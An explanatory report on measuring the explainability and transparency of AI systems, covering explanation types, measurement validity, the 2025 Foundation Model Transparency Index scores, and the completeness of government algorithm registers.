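# Measuring the explainability of AI systems: metrics, audits and disclosure gaps

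## What explainability means and what can be counted

Explainability is the degree to which someone can learn why an AI system produced a given output, in a form they can understand and use. Banks, employers, public agencies and online platforms use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people, and many of these organisations say they can explain the results. Outsiders can at least partly check these claims by scoring what an organisation publishes, testing its explanations in a laboratory, or requesting an explanation and examining the response.

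Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year applies to her bank for a loan. A scoring model uses the facts in her application to calculate a score, which falls below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses her. The company that built the model is the developer, and the bank, which uses it on other people, is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. A regulator may want to know whether the bank obeyed the law, and an auditor may examine the system on someone's behalf.

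These parties have very different information. The developer knows how it built and trained the model but has probably never heard of the applicant. The bank has her file and her score but may have only a rough idea of how the model gets from one to the other. The applicant has only a letter, while the regulator and the auditor see whatever the law or a contract entitles them to see.

### Explainability and transparency

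Transparency is the availability of information about a system or its maker, whether or not that information explains any single output. A company can therefore disclose a good deal without explaining to a loan applicant why they were refused. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a yearly scoring of companies that build large general-purpose AI models. It lists 100 items that a company might disclose, including the sources of its training data, the water used in a training run and the way the company organises its staff. Only one item comes near the reasons for a particular output: whether end users can see the "intermediate tokens", the text that a model produces on the way to its answer.

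A bank can keep its model secret and still tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives this example and argues that an explanation can help a person without conveying the algorithm's internal logic. Disclosing that logic could reveal trade secrets, compromise other people's privacy or help applicants game the system.

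Usage in the field is less consistent. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why". ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a specification from the two international standards bodies, groups these concepts under explainability, which it defines as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) uses transparency mainly for the disclosure of technical properties. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), which appeared while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, points out that European law treats transparency as a means to other ends such as accountability, whereas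 researchers on explainable AI tend to treat it as a property of the algorithm and a goal in itself. What a bank promises by calling its system "explainable" therefore depends on the definition it uses.

The wording of a definition affects what counts as an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) found no universally applicable definition and compared four existing ones. Three of the four require an explanation to make its audience understand the matter. The paper's own definition requires only that the information contribute to understanding, for a member of a particular group, in a particular context and with a particular goal. A letter that leaves the applicant half informed is not an explanation under the strict wording, but it is under the looser one. Because the definition includes the audience and the goal, the same letter may count as an explanation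 for the applicant but not for the auditor.

### The main forms of explanation

Suppose the bank uses a simple model that gives two points for every £1,000 of income and takes off ten for each missed payment on record. The bank lends at 80 points or more. The applicant earns £30,000 and has one missed payment, so she scores 60 − 10 = 50.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output, relative to a point of comparison. For example, an applicant who scores 50 is 30 points short of a reference applicant with £40,000 and a clean record, who scores 80. Her income accounts for 20 of those points and her missed payment for 10. When a model combines many more inputs in ways that do not add up so neatly, separate tools have to estimate the shares. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), describes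 the two best-known tools. LIME runs the model on inputs close to the real one, fits a simple model to the outputs and takes the shares from that simple model. SHAP treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and divides the output among them. Both give post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output rather than taking them directly from the model's own workings.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the outcome. With £45,000 the applicant would have scored 90 − 10 = 80 and got the loan. In Wachter and colleagues' general form, the system returned score *p* because certain variables had values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; had they been *v*₁′, *v*₂′, with everything else constant, it would have returned *p*′. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but there are usually several changes that would work (£40,000 and a clean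 record would also reach 80), and the smallest may be one the person cannot make. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one.

An organisation can also give a general description of a system's logic, which is the same for everybody. A bank might say that it weighs income and missed payments. If the model were two lines long and the applicant had the weights, she could work out how it reached her result, but she could not do this with a large model.

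Language models also produce a chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before an answer. If the bank had a language model assess the application, the model might write a fluent paragraph about her income and payment history. It would take a separate test to determine whether the answer depended on anything in that paragraph.

The best form depends on what the applicant needs. If the missed payment is a clerical error, the attribution shows her something to dispute, whereas the sentence about £45,000 leaves it out. But correcting the error would lift her only to 60, and the attribution does not show what income would then be enough.

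### Five questions that can be measured

Nobody can observe explainability directly. It is what social scientists call a construct, like socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains that researchers have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and that the inference always rests on assumptions. It helps to split explainability into narrower questions, each tied to something observable.

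| Question | What one could count in the loan case | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation publish or promise an explanation? | Whether the bank's and the developer's documents contain a given item | Scores for published documents; counts of reports and register entries that the law requires |
| Can a person obtain it? | The share of refused applicants who ask for reasons and receive reasons for their own case | Access requests, in which people formally demand their data and information on its use; outside tests of platforms |
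| Is it true to the system? | How often the model's output changes in the way the explanation implies | Laboratory tests; outside tests of platforms; third-party audits, by bodies that neither built nor use the system |
| Do people understand it? | The share of applicants who can predict the model's output for a changed application | Studies with people |
| Can people use it to act or to contest? | The share who pick a change that would work, or who spot an error in their file | Studies with people; the results of requests and complaints |

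A good answer to one of these is weak evidence about the others. This is clearest for publication and delivery, since a bank may promise reasons on its website but send refused customers a form letter. A disclosure gap is the difference between what an organisation states, or must state, and what a person or an auditor can obtain, so finding one requires measuring both. Research on explanations has mostly measured other things. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, sorts the existing measures into those that assess the explanation itself and those that assess its effects on users, and neither group covers whether users receive an explanation at all.

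An explanation can also be understandable but wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the system actually did. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from whether an explanation exists and whether it is understandable. They note that a system can meet those two requirements while misdescribing its own process. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) goes further and treats truth as separate from explainability altogether, since many good scientific explanations have turned out to be wrong. That use of the word is defensible, but it serves the applicant poorly. If the bank's letter gives her income as the reason when the model actually marked her down for her postcode, the letter's clarity makes things worse, because she will put her effort into the wrong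 thing.

Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the decision was right. A person needs an accurate account of a bad decision to challenge it, as with the clerical error in the applicant's file.

How much an explanation should contain depends on the reader. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most audiences, while a short one is clear but incomplete. Gyevnar and colleagues note that even the weights of a linear regression, one of the simplest models in use, will probably mean nothing to a layperson. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) compares the problem to a surveillance camera outside a bank. The camera records hundreds of hours of excellent video, but an investigator wants only three seconds of it. Which seconds matter depends on what the investigator is trying to find out, so the camera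 can't select them. Similarly, a developer who makes a system explainable in this sense has supplied the information, but someone still has to find the part that answers the applicant's question.

An explanation that is true and well understood may still be useless. Wachter and colleagues list three things an explanation can do for the person affected: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for next time. An applicant who learns that her age counted against her cannot change it, but she may have strong grounds to contest the decision. Some legal scholars reviewed by Gyevnar and colleagues would judge explanations mainly by how much they help people contest decisions. Others fear that a legal right to an explanation could end up excusing poor automated decisions as long as everyone affected receives some explanation.

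### What makes a good indicator

An indicator is a defined item that someone can check or count, such as whether a company publishes a certain fact. "The refusal letter names at least one fact from the applicant's file that lowered the score" is an indicator, because two people reading the same letter can both look for that fact. "The bank explains its decisions" is too vague to be an indicator.

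Even simple quantities need careful definitions. Jacobs and Wallach use height as their example. Before measuring it, one has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and standing height may be the wrong thing to measure for a person in a wheelchair. Wan and colleagues give each of their items a name, a short definition, longer notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a disclosure that does. The notes and the example probably help most in keeping scores consistent, since scorers disagree mainly on hard cases.

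A count also needs a known denominator. Suppose the bank refused 20,000 applicants last year, 500 of them asked for reasons, and it gave reasons to 400. It answered 80 per cent of requests, and gave reasons to 2 per cent of the people who might have wanted them. Both percentages are useful, but readers can't calculate either if the bank announces only the 400. The same goes for samples of companies. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13, so their averages describe those 13 and not the industry.

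Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between independent scorers. Jacobs and Wallach define it but leave it out of their own framework because, they say, it matters most for qualitative methods. It matters here because reading documents and deciding whether they satisfy a definition is a qualitative method. Raw agreement overstates reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each mark 90 of 100 letters "yes" at random will agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 85, they have done hardly better than chance. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Software does not remove the problem. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for company information but reviewed by hand everything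 the agents retrieved, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the same concerns about measurement for language models used as judges.

Scores should also stay stable when what they measure hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness rated him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

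The hardest requirement is validity, measurement theorists' term for a sound link between the indicator and the thing it stands for. Many American health systems chose patients for extra care with models that used expected costs as a stand-in for needs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had worse access to care, so even accurate cost figures could understate Black patients' needs. In one such model, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

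Measures of explainability can be mistaken for explainability itself. The length of a model's documentation is easy to count, but it has no necessary connection with whether applicants can learn why they were refused. Satisfaction ratings are not much safer as a measure of understanding, since an applicant can be content with a letter she has misread. Agreement between two measures does not establish that either is valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores for the risk of reoffending will tend to match if they all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Two transparency scores that both draw on published documents could match for the same sort of reason, even if neither reflects what reaches the applicant.

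Metrics that track explainability more closely tend to cost more. Sovrano and colleagues reviewed existing metrics and found that those grounded in cognitive science, which look at an explanation's effect on the person receiving it, all needed human subjects, making them expensive and hard to reproduce. Metrics that a computer can run unaided are cheaper and easier to repeat, but many suit only one format of explanation and take little account of who is asking or why.

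## Scores for what AI developers publish

Whether an organisation publishes information is the easiest of the five questions to answer, because anyone can check a document against a list. The best-known list for AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have compiled three times since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other organisations can build on. If the bank in the loan example rented a language model to read its applications, the index might cover the model's developer but would not cover the bank.

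### How the index works

The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Wan and colleagues sort the 2025 indicators into three domains. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and paid human labour. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model's properties, its tested abilities and risks, and how the company releases it. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model and under what rules, and how the company responds when something goes wrong.

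The team chooses companies that develop prominent models, with some variety of country and type of model, and leaves out universities and non-profits. In spring 2025 it asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model, answering every indicator. Seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy. The team then wrote reports for six companies that it thought too important to omit, using only what those companies had already published.

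Two team members independently score every indicator for every company, then settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 pairs of scores, compared with about 85 per cent in both earlier editions. If each scorer said "yes" about 31 per cent of the time (the final average minus the points that companies gained later), they would agree by chance on about 57 per cent of pairs. Cohen's kappa would then be roughly 0.75, which is respectable for a task that depends on reading and judgement.

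Each company then sees its draft scores and has a week to respond. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators on average, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A draft score of zero often meant only that the scorers had missed something or that the company had not yet explained it clearly. The team's experiment with an AI search agent also suggests that scorers miss information. For the six companies without reports of their own, the agent found useful information that the human searchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information they had found on eight.

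### Scoring one indicator

One indicator, "data size", covers whether the company discloses how much data it used to build the model. The notes require a figure in suitable units, to at least one significant figure, with text, images and other kinds of data listed separately. The figure must cover the data actually used in training. A sample answer gives the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), images and hours of audio.

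Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, publishes the completed reports. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM gets the point for stating that it trained its Granite models on 12 trillion tokens. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, the same entry reads "Not disclosed" and scores zero.

Other indicators require more judgment from the scorers. When asked how it processes its training data, OpenAI cited a passage in its published documentation about "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The scorers found nothing substantive in the passage and did not award the point. IBM received the point for describing eight steps, including removing duplicates and material from blocklisted websites.

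A company can also earn points without revealing much. IBM received three points for stating that it had acquired no new data made by human workers, one each for the sources of such data, the instructions to the workers, and their pay and conditions. It received another for describing what it pays its data suppliers, although it said that a contract prevented it from discussing one of them. The team would even have given a point for workers' conditions to a company that admitted it did not know what they were.

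A company gets a point for making a statement that meets the definition, and the team never tests whether the statement is true. Nobody outside IBM counted the 12 trillion tokens, and an outsider could hardly do so because the training data is private. Every score based on documents has the same limit.

### Results of the three editions

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, from October 2023, scored 10 companies on public information that its researchers had gathered, and the average was 37 out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same 100 indicators to 14 companies, which wrote their own reports, and the average rose to 58. In the third edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40.69.

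| Company and model (2025) | Who wrote the report | Score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | −5 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Company | 35 | −14 |
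| DeepSeek, R1 | Index team | 32 | New |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | New |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Index team | 14 | New |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | New |

One passage in the paper gives Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28, but the published average matches only the scores in the table. No fourth edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the newest scores describe models from the first half of 2025. Developers have since replaced most of those models.

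IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. The company satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. The upstream domain was the most opaque, with companies earning 27 per cent of the available points on average, against 46 per cent in the model domain and 49 per cent downstream. Companies scored lowest, at 15 per cent, on the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They also did poorly on how much people use their models and for what (25 per cent) and on computing power (26 per cent). Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training.

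Disclosure is much better where it helps to sell or protect a product. Every company published terms of use, and 12 of the 13 published test results on their model's abilities. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated a memorized answer.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have reason to demand information because they take on some of a model's risks, while ordinary consumers are less able to use it. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the sample has only four such companies (the fourth, Amazon, scored 39). If it is right, consumers get less information partly because they have less bargaining power.

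### Whether companies became less open

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results. The average score fell by 17 points, but the companies, the indicators and the method of collecting information all changed between the two editions.

Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. Nine companies appear in both editions, and the published changes imply that their scores fell by five or six points on average, about a third of the fall in the overall average. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out must have averaged more than 60 in 2024.

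Scores also differed by who wrote the reports. The seven companies that wrote their own in 2025 averaged 54, while the other six averaged 25. The 2024 average, when every company wrote its own report, was not far above 54. Scores for the seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell by less than two points on average, because large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset the losses at the others.

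Looking only at those seven makes the industry seem more open than it is, however. A company that stops answering questions has become less open, and the results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Companies that did not write reports were also less open on matters that anyone can check from outside. They averaged 3.5 points on six indicators of this kind, including whether the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can be downloaded, while companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6.

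The average score rose by 21 points in 2024, when companies wrote their own reports for the first time and released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The gain was real, because that information became public. But much of the rise came from asking companies directly, and they might not have volunteered the same facts.

The effect of the new indicators is harder to isolate. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine were unchanged. Several became stricter. The team had previously given credit for descriptions of a model's abilities as vague as "text generation", but now required a list of the abilities the company had specifically trained for. Others became easier, since a company now had to name only its five largest sources of data instead of all of them. IBM and Writer improved a great deal under the new rules, so the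 rules did not force every company's score down. Measuring their effect would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, which Wan and colleagues do not report doing.

They do acknowledge these complications, and they reply with narrower comparisons. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven got lower scores in 2025. They also compare what the same companies wrote on the same topics in each year, and here the evidence of a decline is strongest:

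- AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and it gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power and no longer named one.
- Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.
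- Mistral's model in 2024 had downloadable weights, and its 2025 flagship did not.

The companies stopped giving the equivalent figures for newer models, though they did not retract the old ones. For a customer choosing a model today, the effect is much the same as a retraction. Stricter rules cannot explain every lost point. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), a report from the previous edition, gives almost the same requirements for "data size" as the 2025 edition, so AI21 Labs would probably have lost that point under the old wording too.

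Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average score rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, despite a fall in the last year. AI21 Labs gained 41 points over the two years and Amazon 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The scores are therefore better evidence of a widening split between companies than of a general decline. The specific information that companies stopped publishing is better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score is.

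### How far the index bears on explainability

The index reveals very little about whether anyone can learn why a model produced a given output. None of its 100 indicators covers feature attributions, counterfactual explanations, tests of faithfulness or evidence that users understood an explanation. The closest indicator, on intermediate tokens, is easier to satisfy than it sounds. OpenAI got the point because it shows users summaries of o3's chain of thought and explains why it withholds the full text. The notes also allow a company that shows nothing to give a justification instead. In the team's sample of a satisfactory answer, a company withholds most of the reasoning from users so that others can't train rival models on it, and shows it only to a few researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

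A developer could therefore score 100 without showing an ordinary user a word of its model's reasoning.

The earlier editions came slightly closer to measuring explainability, with indicators on whether a company justified its enforcement of its usage rules and whether users could appeal. A suspended user wants reasons for much the same purposes as a refused loan applicant. In 2025 the team replaced these indicators with ones on how often companies enforce their rules and how the rules vary by region.

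Some of the index indirectly helps people who have to explain a decision. If the loan applicant complains after six months and an auditor wants to rerun her application, the auditor has to know which version of the model the bank used and whether the developer has changed it since. All 13 companies publish a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclose no policy on how they number and retire versions. Information about a model's training data and known weaknesses could also help the bank decide whether to use the model for loans.

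For these purposes, the individual entries are more useful than the total. Google and Amazon scored 41 and 39 but got different results on 18 indicators, of which Google alone satisfied ten and Amazon alone satisfied eight. The total also gives a disclosure about water use the same weight as one about the model's tested risks, a difficulty for any combined score.

High scores partly reflect the effort a company puts into its report. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers the team supplied. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it also shows that a company can tailor its report to the scoring. The paper discloses that the Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google and states that these did not affect the scores. The centre publishes the reports with a reason for each decision, so readers can at least check the scoring.

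For 30 indicators, Google acknowledged that it does not publish the information, and in some cases it gave specific reasons. It argued, for instance, that figures on computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. Anthropic used one general sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Neither reply earns a point on most indicators, but a regulator can examine Google's specific arguments and has almost nothing to assess in Anthropic's general sentence.

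### Other scores for published documents

Two projects from 2026 also assess what developers publish, for different readers. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for German public bodies choosing a language model. They work at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, and report that public bodies often choose models because of media coverage or a preference for a domestic supplier. They test how well 39 models summarise documents, answer questions and extract topics in German, and use a set of questions to assess how transparent each model's provider is. Transparency is one of four "governance" criteria, along with made-up content, energy use and political values.

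This design helps buyers by showing transparency next to performance, so they can see what they would give up by choosing a model from a more transparent provider. It also scores individual models, which is useful because one company's models can differ a great deal. Mistral's score in the Stanford index fell from 55 to 18 with a switch from an open-weight model to a closed one, so neither score would be a reliable guide to its other products.

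The transparency score in the benchmark by Dalerci and colleagues has the same basic limits as the Stanford index. They examine the benchmark's statistical precision, the reliability of the language models used as judges, the influence of the private test data, sensitivity to prompt wording, and the accuracy of the energy estimates, but none of these checks is specific to the transparency score.

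Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) focuses on how well 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. Its staff reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on societal effects, reporting incidents and policy breaches, and sharing user feedback. For each practice, they rated the progress of the leading organisations and of the rest separately, as limited, moderate or significant.

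The leaders made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest of the field made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The published summary gives the rest of the field's progress on usage information as "limited" in one version of the ratings and "moderate" in the other. This may be a slip, but broad verbal ratings are hard to check because readers cannot trace them to a list of yes-or-no decisions, as they can with the Stanford reports. None of the four practices concerns explanations of individual outputs.

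These instruments are a weak basis for judging whether different scorers would agree on which developers are open. Partnership on AI's summary neither names nor ranks the 13 organisations, so readers cannot match its ratings to the Stanford scores from the summary alone. The German benchmark ranks models, so comparing it with a ranking of companies would require choosing a model to represent each company. The instruments also cover different periods, and the Stanford scores describe flagship models as of May 2025.

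The findings overlap more on topics. Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. The public can know more about usage even though usage data was one of the most opaque topics in the Stanford index, because a few detailed publications can add a lot to public knowledge without changing what most companies do. Wan and colleagues single out Anthropic for publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations, but six of the 13 companies scored zero on usage data and none gave detailed figures on total use.

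The word "open" can mislead, because in the industry it usually means that anyone can download a model's weights. In the Stanford index, the five developers with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points and the other eight averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for this entire lead, and the other three (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a check of 16 notable open releases in August 2026. None came with the recipe for the training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires for AI.

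Scorers can also reach different results from the same definition. The Stanford indicator on whether outsiders could reproduce the training data draws on the Open Source Initiative's criteria. IBM received the point even though some of the datasets on its list are its own and are not public. The scorers required nothing for data that a company had developed internally. An outsider could not rebuild the full training set from IBM's list, so a scorer who took "reproduce" literally would have refused the point.

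## Reports and registers that the law requires

The companies that declined to write a report for the Stanford index risked nothing worse than a low score. Governments can go further and make disclosure a duty. Since 2020 they have placed such duties on public bodies that use algorithms, on online platforms that remove posts, and on developers of the most capable AI models. These organisations have to publish information for everyone, or file it with a regulator, whether or not anybody asks. (The refused loan applicant's right to demand reasons for her own case comes from other laws.)

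Counting the filings shows how many organisations complied, at least in form, but finding out how many did not is much harder because organisations that filed no report do not appear in the count.

### Registers of government algorithms

An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from these registers, covering 72 countries. Their counts for three of the best-documented registers are below.

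| Register | Who has to report | Force of the duty | Entries, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and certain other public bodies | Government policy, no penalty | 133 |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Nobody by law | Ministries' promise to register high-risk AI systems | 1,507 |
| US inventory of AI use cases | Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Statute and presidential order | 3,611 (for 2025) |

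The British standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Departments fill in a template with a simple overview of the tool and a longer description of how it works, and the government posts both on a searchable website. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) points out that no regulator reviews the entries and that a department can deploy a tool it has not registered.

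The register had fewer than ten entries in 2022. Pi and colleagues date the duty to report from February 2024, although *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives 2025. The government also promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025. According to the article, it did so. The promise did not cover tools that departments had missed or had adopted since, or the public bodies attached to departments.

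The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and includes municipalities and provinces as well as ministries. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. Only 41 concerned high-risk AI systems, a category from the EU's AI Act, and more than half concerned algorithms that their owners did not class even as "impactful". Nearly 150 of the country's 342 municipalities had published nothing. Some may have nothing to register, but the dashboard does not distinguish them from municipalities that have not yet registered their algorithms.

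In *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) called for a legal duty to register algorithms. Two months later, the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) rejected the idea for the time being in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). It relied instead on the ministries' promise to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, and asked the government's own auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries.

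The American inventory has the firmest legal basis. Each agency posts a spreadsheet on its own website, such as EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page, and the White House budget office (OMB) combines them. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says that the number of reported uses rose 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. The two figures are evidently based on different versions of the 2024 list.

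Both percentages are poor measures of how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, an increase that accounts for more than a quarter of the total growth on Brookings' figures. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported but had made no major change in its use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The entries also differ greatly in scale. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report ordinary commercial products in consolidated form, so a chatbot that 10,000 employees use need not have its own entry.

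New York City has a similar duty under a local law, and its March 2026 report listed a record number of tools. But City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found in a 2026 follow-up audit that the city had no complete inventory. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, assessed risks on a voluntary or consultative basis, and had no formal process for the public to raise concerns. It had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations.

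### What the entries explain

Das and Guha sorted the questions in 16 registers into 23 common fields. All 16 registers have fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible, and 14 have one for a description. Only the American inventory covers how a person can appeal, and only the American and Dutch ones cover risks. But Pi and colleagues describe the British entries as covering impact assessments and measures to reduce risk, so the two teams seem to have classified the same template differently.

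Long forms tend to be returned incomplete. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies complete only 55 per cent of them on average. Singapore's covers eight, all of them completed. British departments complete nearly every field in their template. Ranking registers by completion rate therefore favours those with short forms, but ranking them by number of fields gives credit for fields left blank.

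The gaps matter most where a system can do the most harm. American agencies marked 445 uses as "high-impact" for 2025 and were supposed to describe the testing, monitoring and appeal processes for them. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings. Agencies also decide which uses get the label. They first presumed another 110 uses were high-impact, then ruled them out, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that she considers this definition extremely narrow. Few officials would say that a score they take into account is the principal basis for their decision, even if it usually determines the outcome.

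There is less evidence on whether the entries explain a system's logic. The studies check whether a field contains an answer, but none reports how often the answer would help a reader understand how the system reaches its results. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) examines the Dutch template, which has a free-text field for "technical functioning". An organisation must state there whether the system is self-learning, but the field has no further structure, so the organisation could fill it in without naming any fact that the system takes into account.

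Peljto and colleagues cite work by Nieuwenhuizen (2024), in which Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups found the entries of limited use. Only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. When the Algoritmeregister surveyed its users, they most wanted fewer empty and badly completed fields. Australia has required AI transparency statements from government bodies since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that researchers found many of them hard to locate or uninformative.

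Two people could produce a better count with fairly little work by reading a random sample of 200 entries and marking whether each one names the main inputs and describes how they affect the result. Even a good score would show only that the entries explain the general logic of a system, not the reasons for any one person's result.

Registers may still do some good inside government. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. A count of entries does not measure this effect, and an outsider would struggle to confirm it.

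### Estimating what is missing

A compliance rate cannot be calculated from a register alone, because the register lists the systems that organisations have registered but not those they should have registered and did not. A ministry with 40 entries may have registered every system it uses or only a tenth of them. Investigators therefore need a second source of information about which systems exist.

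One method is to ask the organisations themselves, as the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) did when it surveyed 70 central government bodies for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024), they reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, of which only 5 per cent were in the register. The Dutch rules did not require all of them to be registered, and 167 were still experiments. But even if every registered system was among the other 266, only about 8 per cent of those would be in the register. A survey also misses any systems that an organisation does not know it uses.

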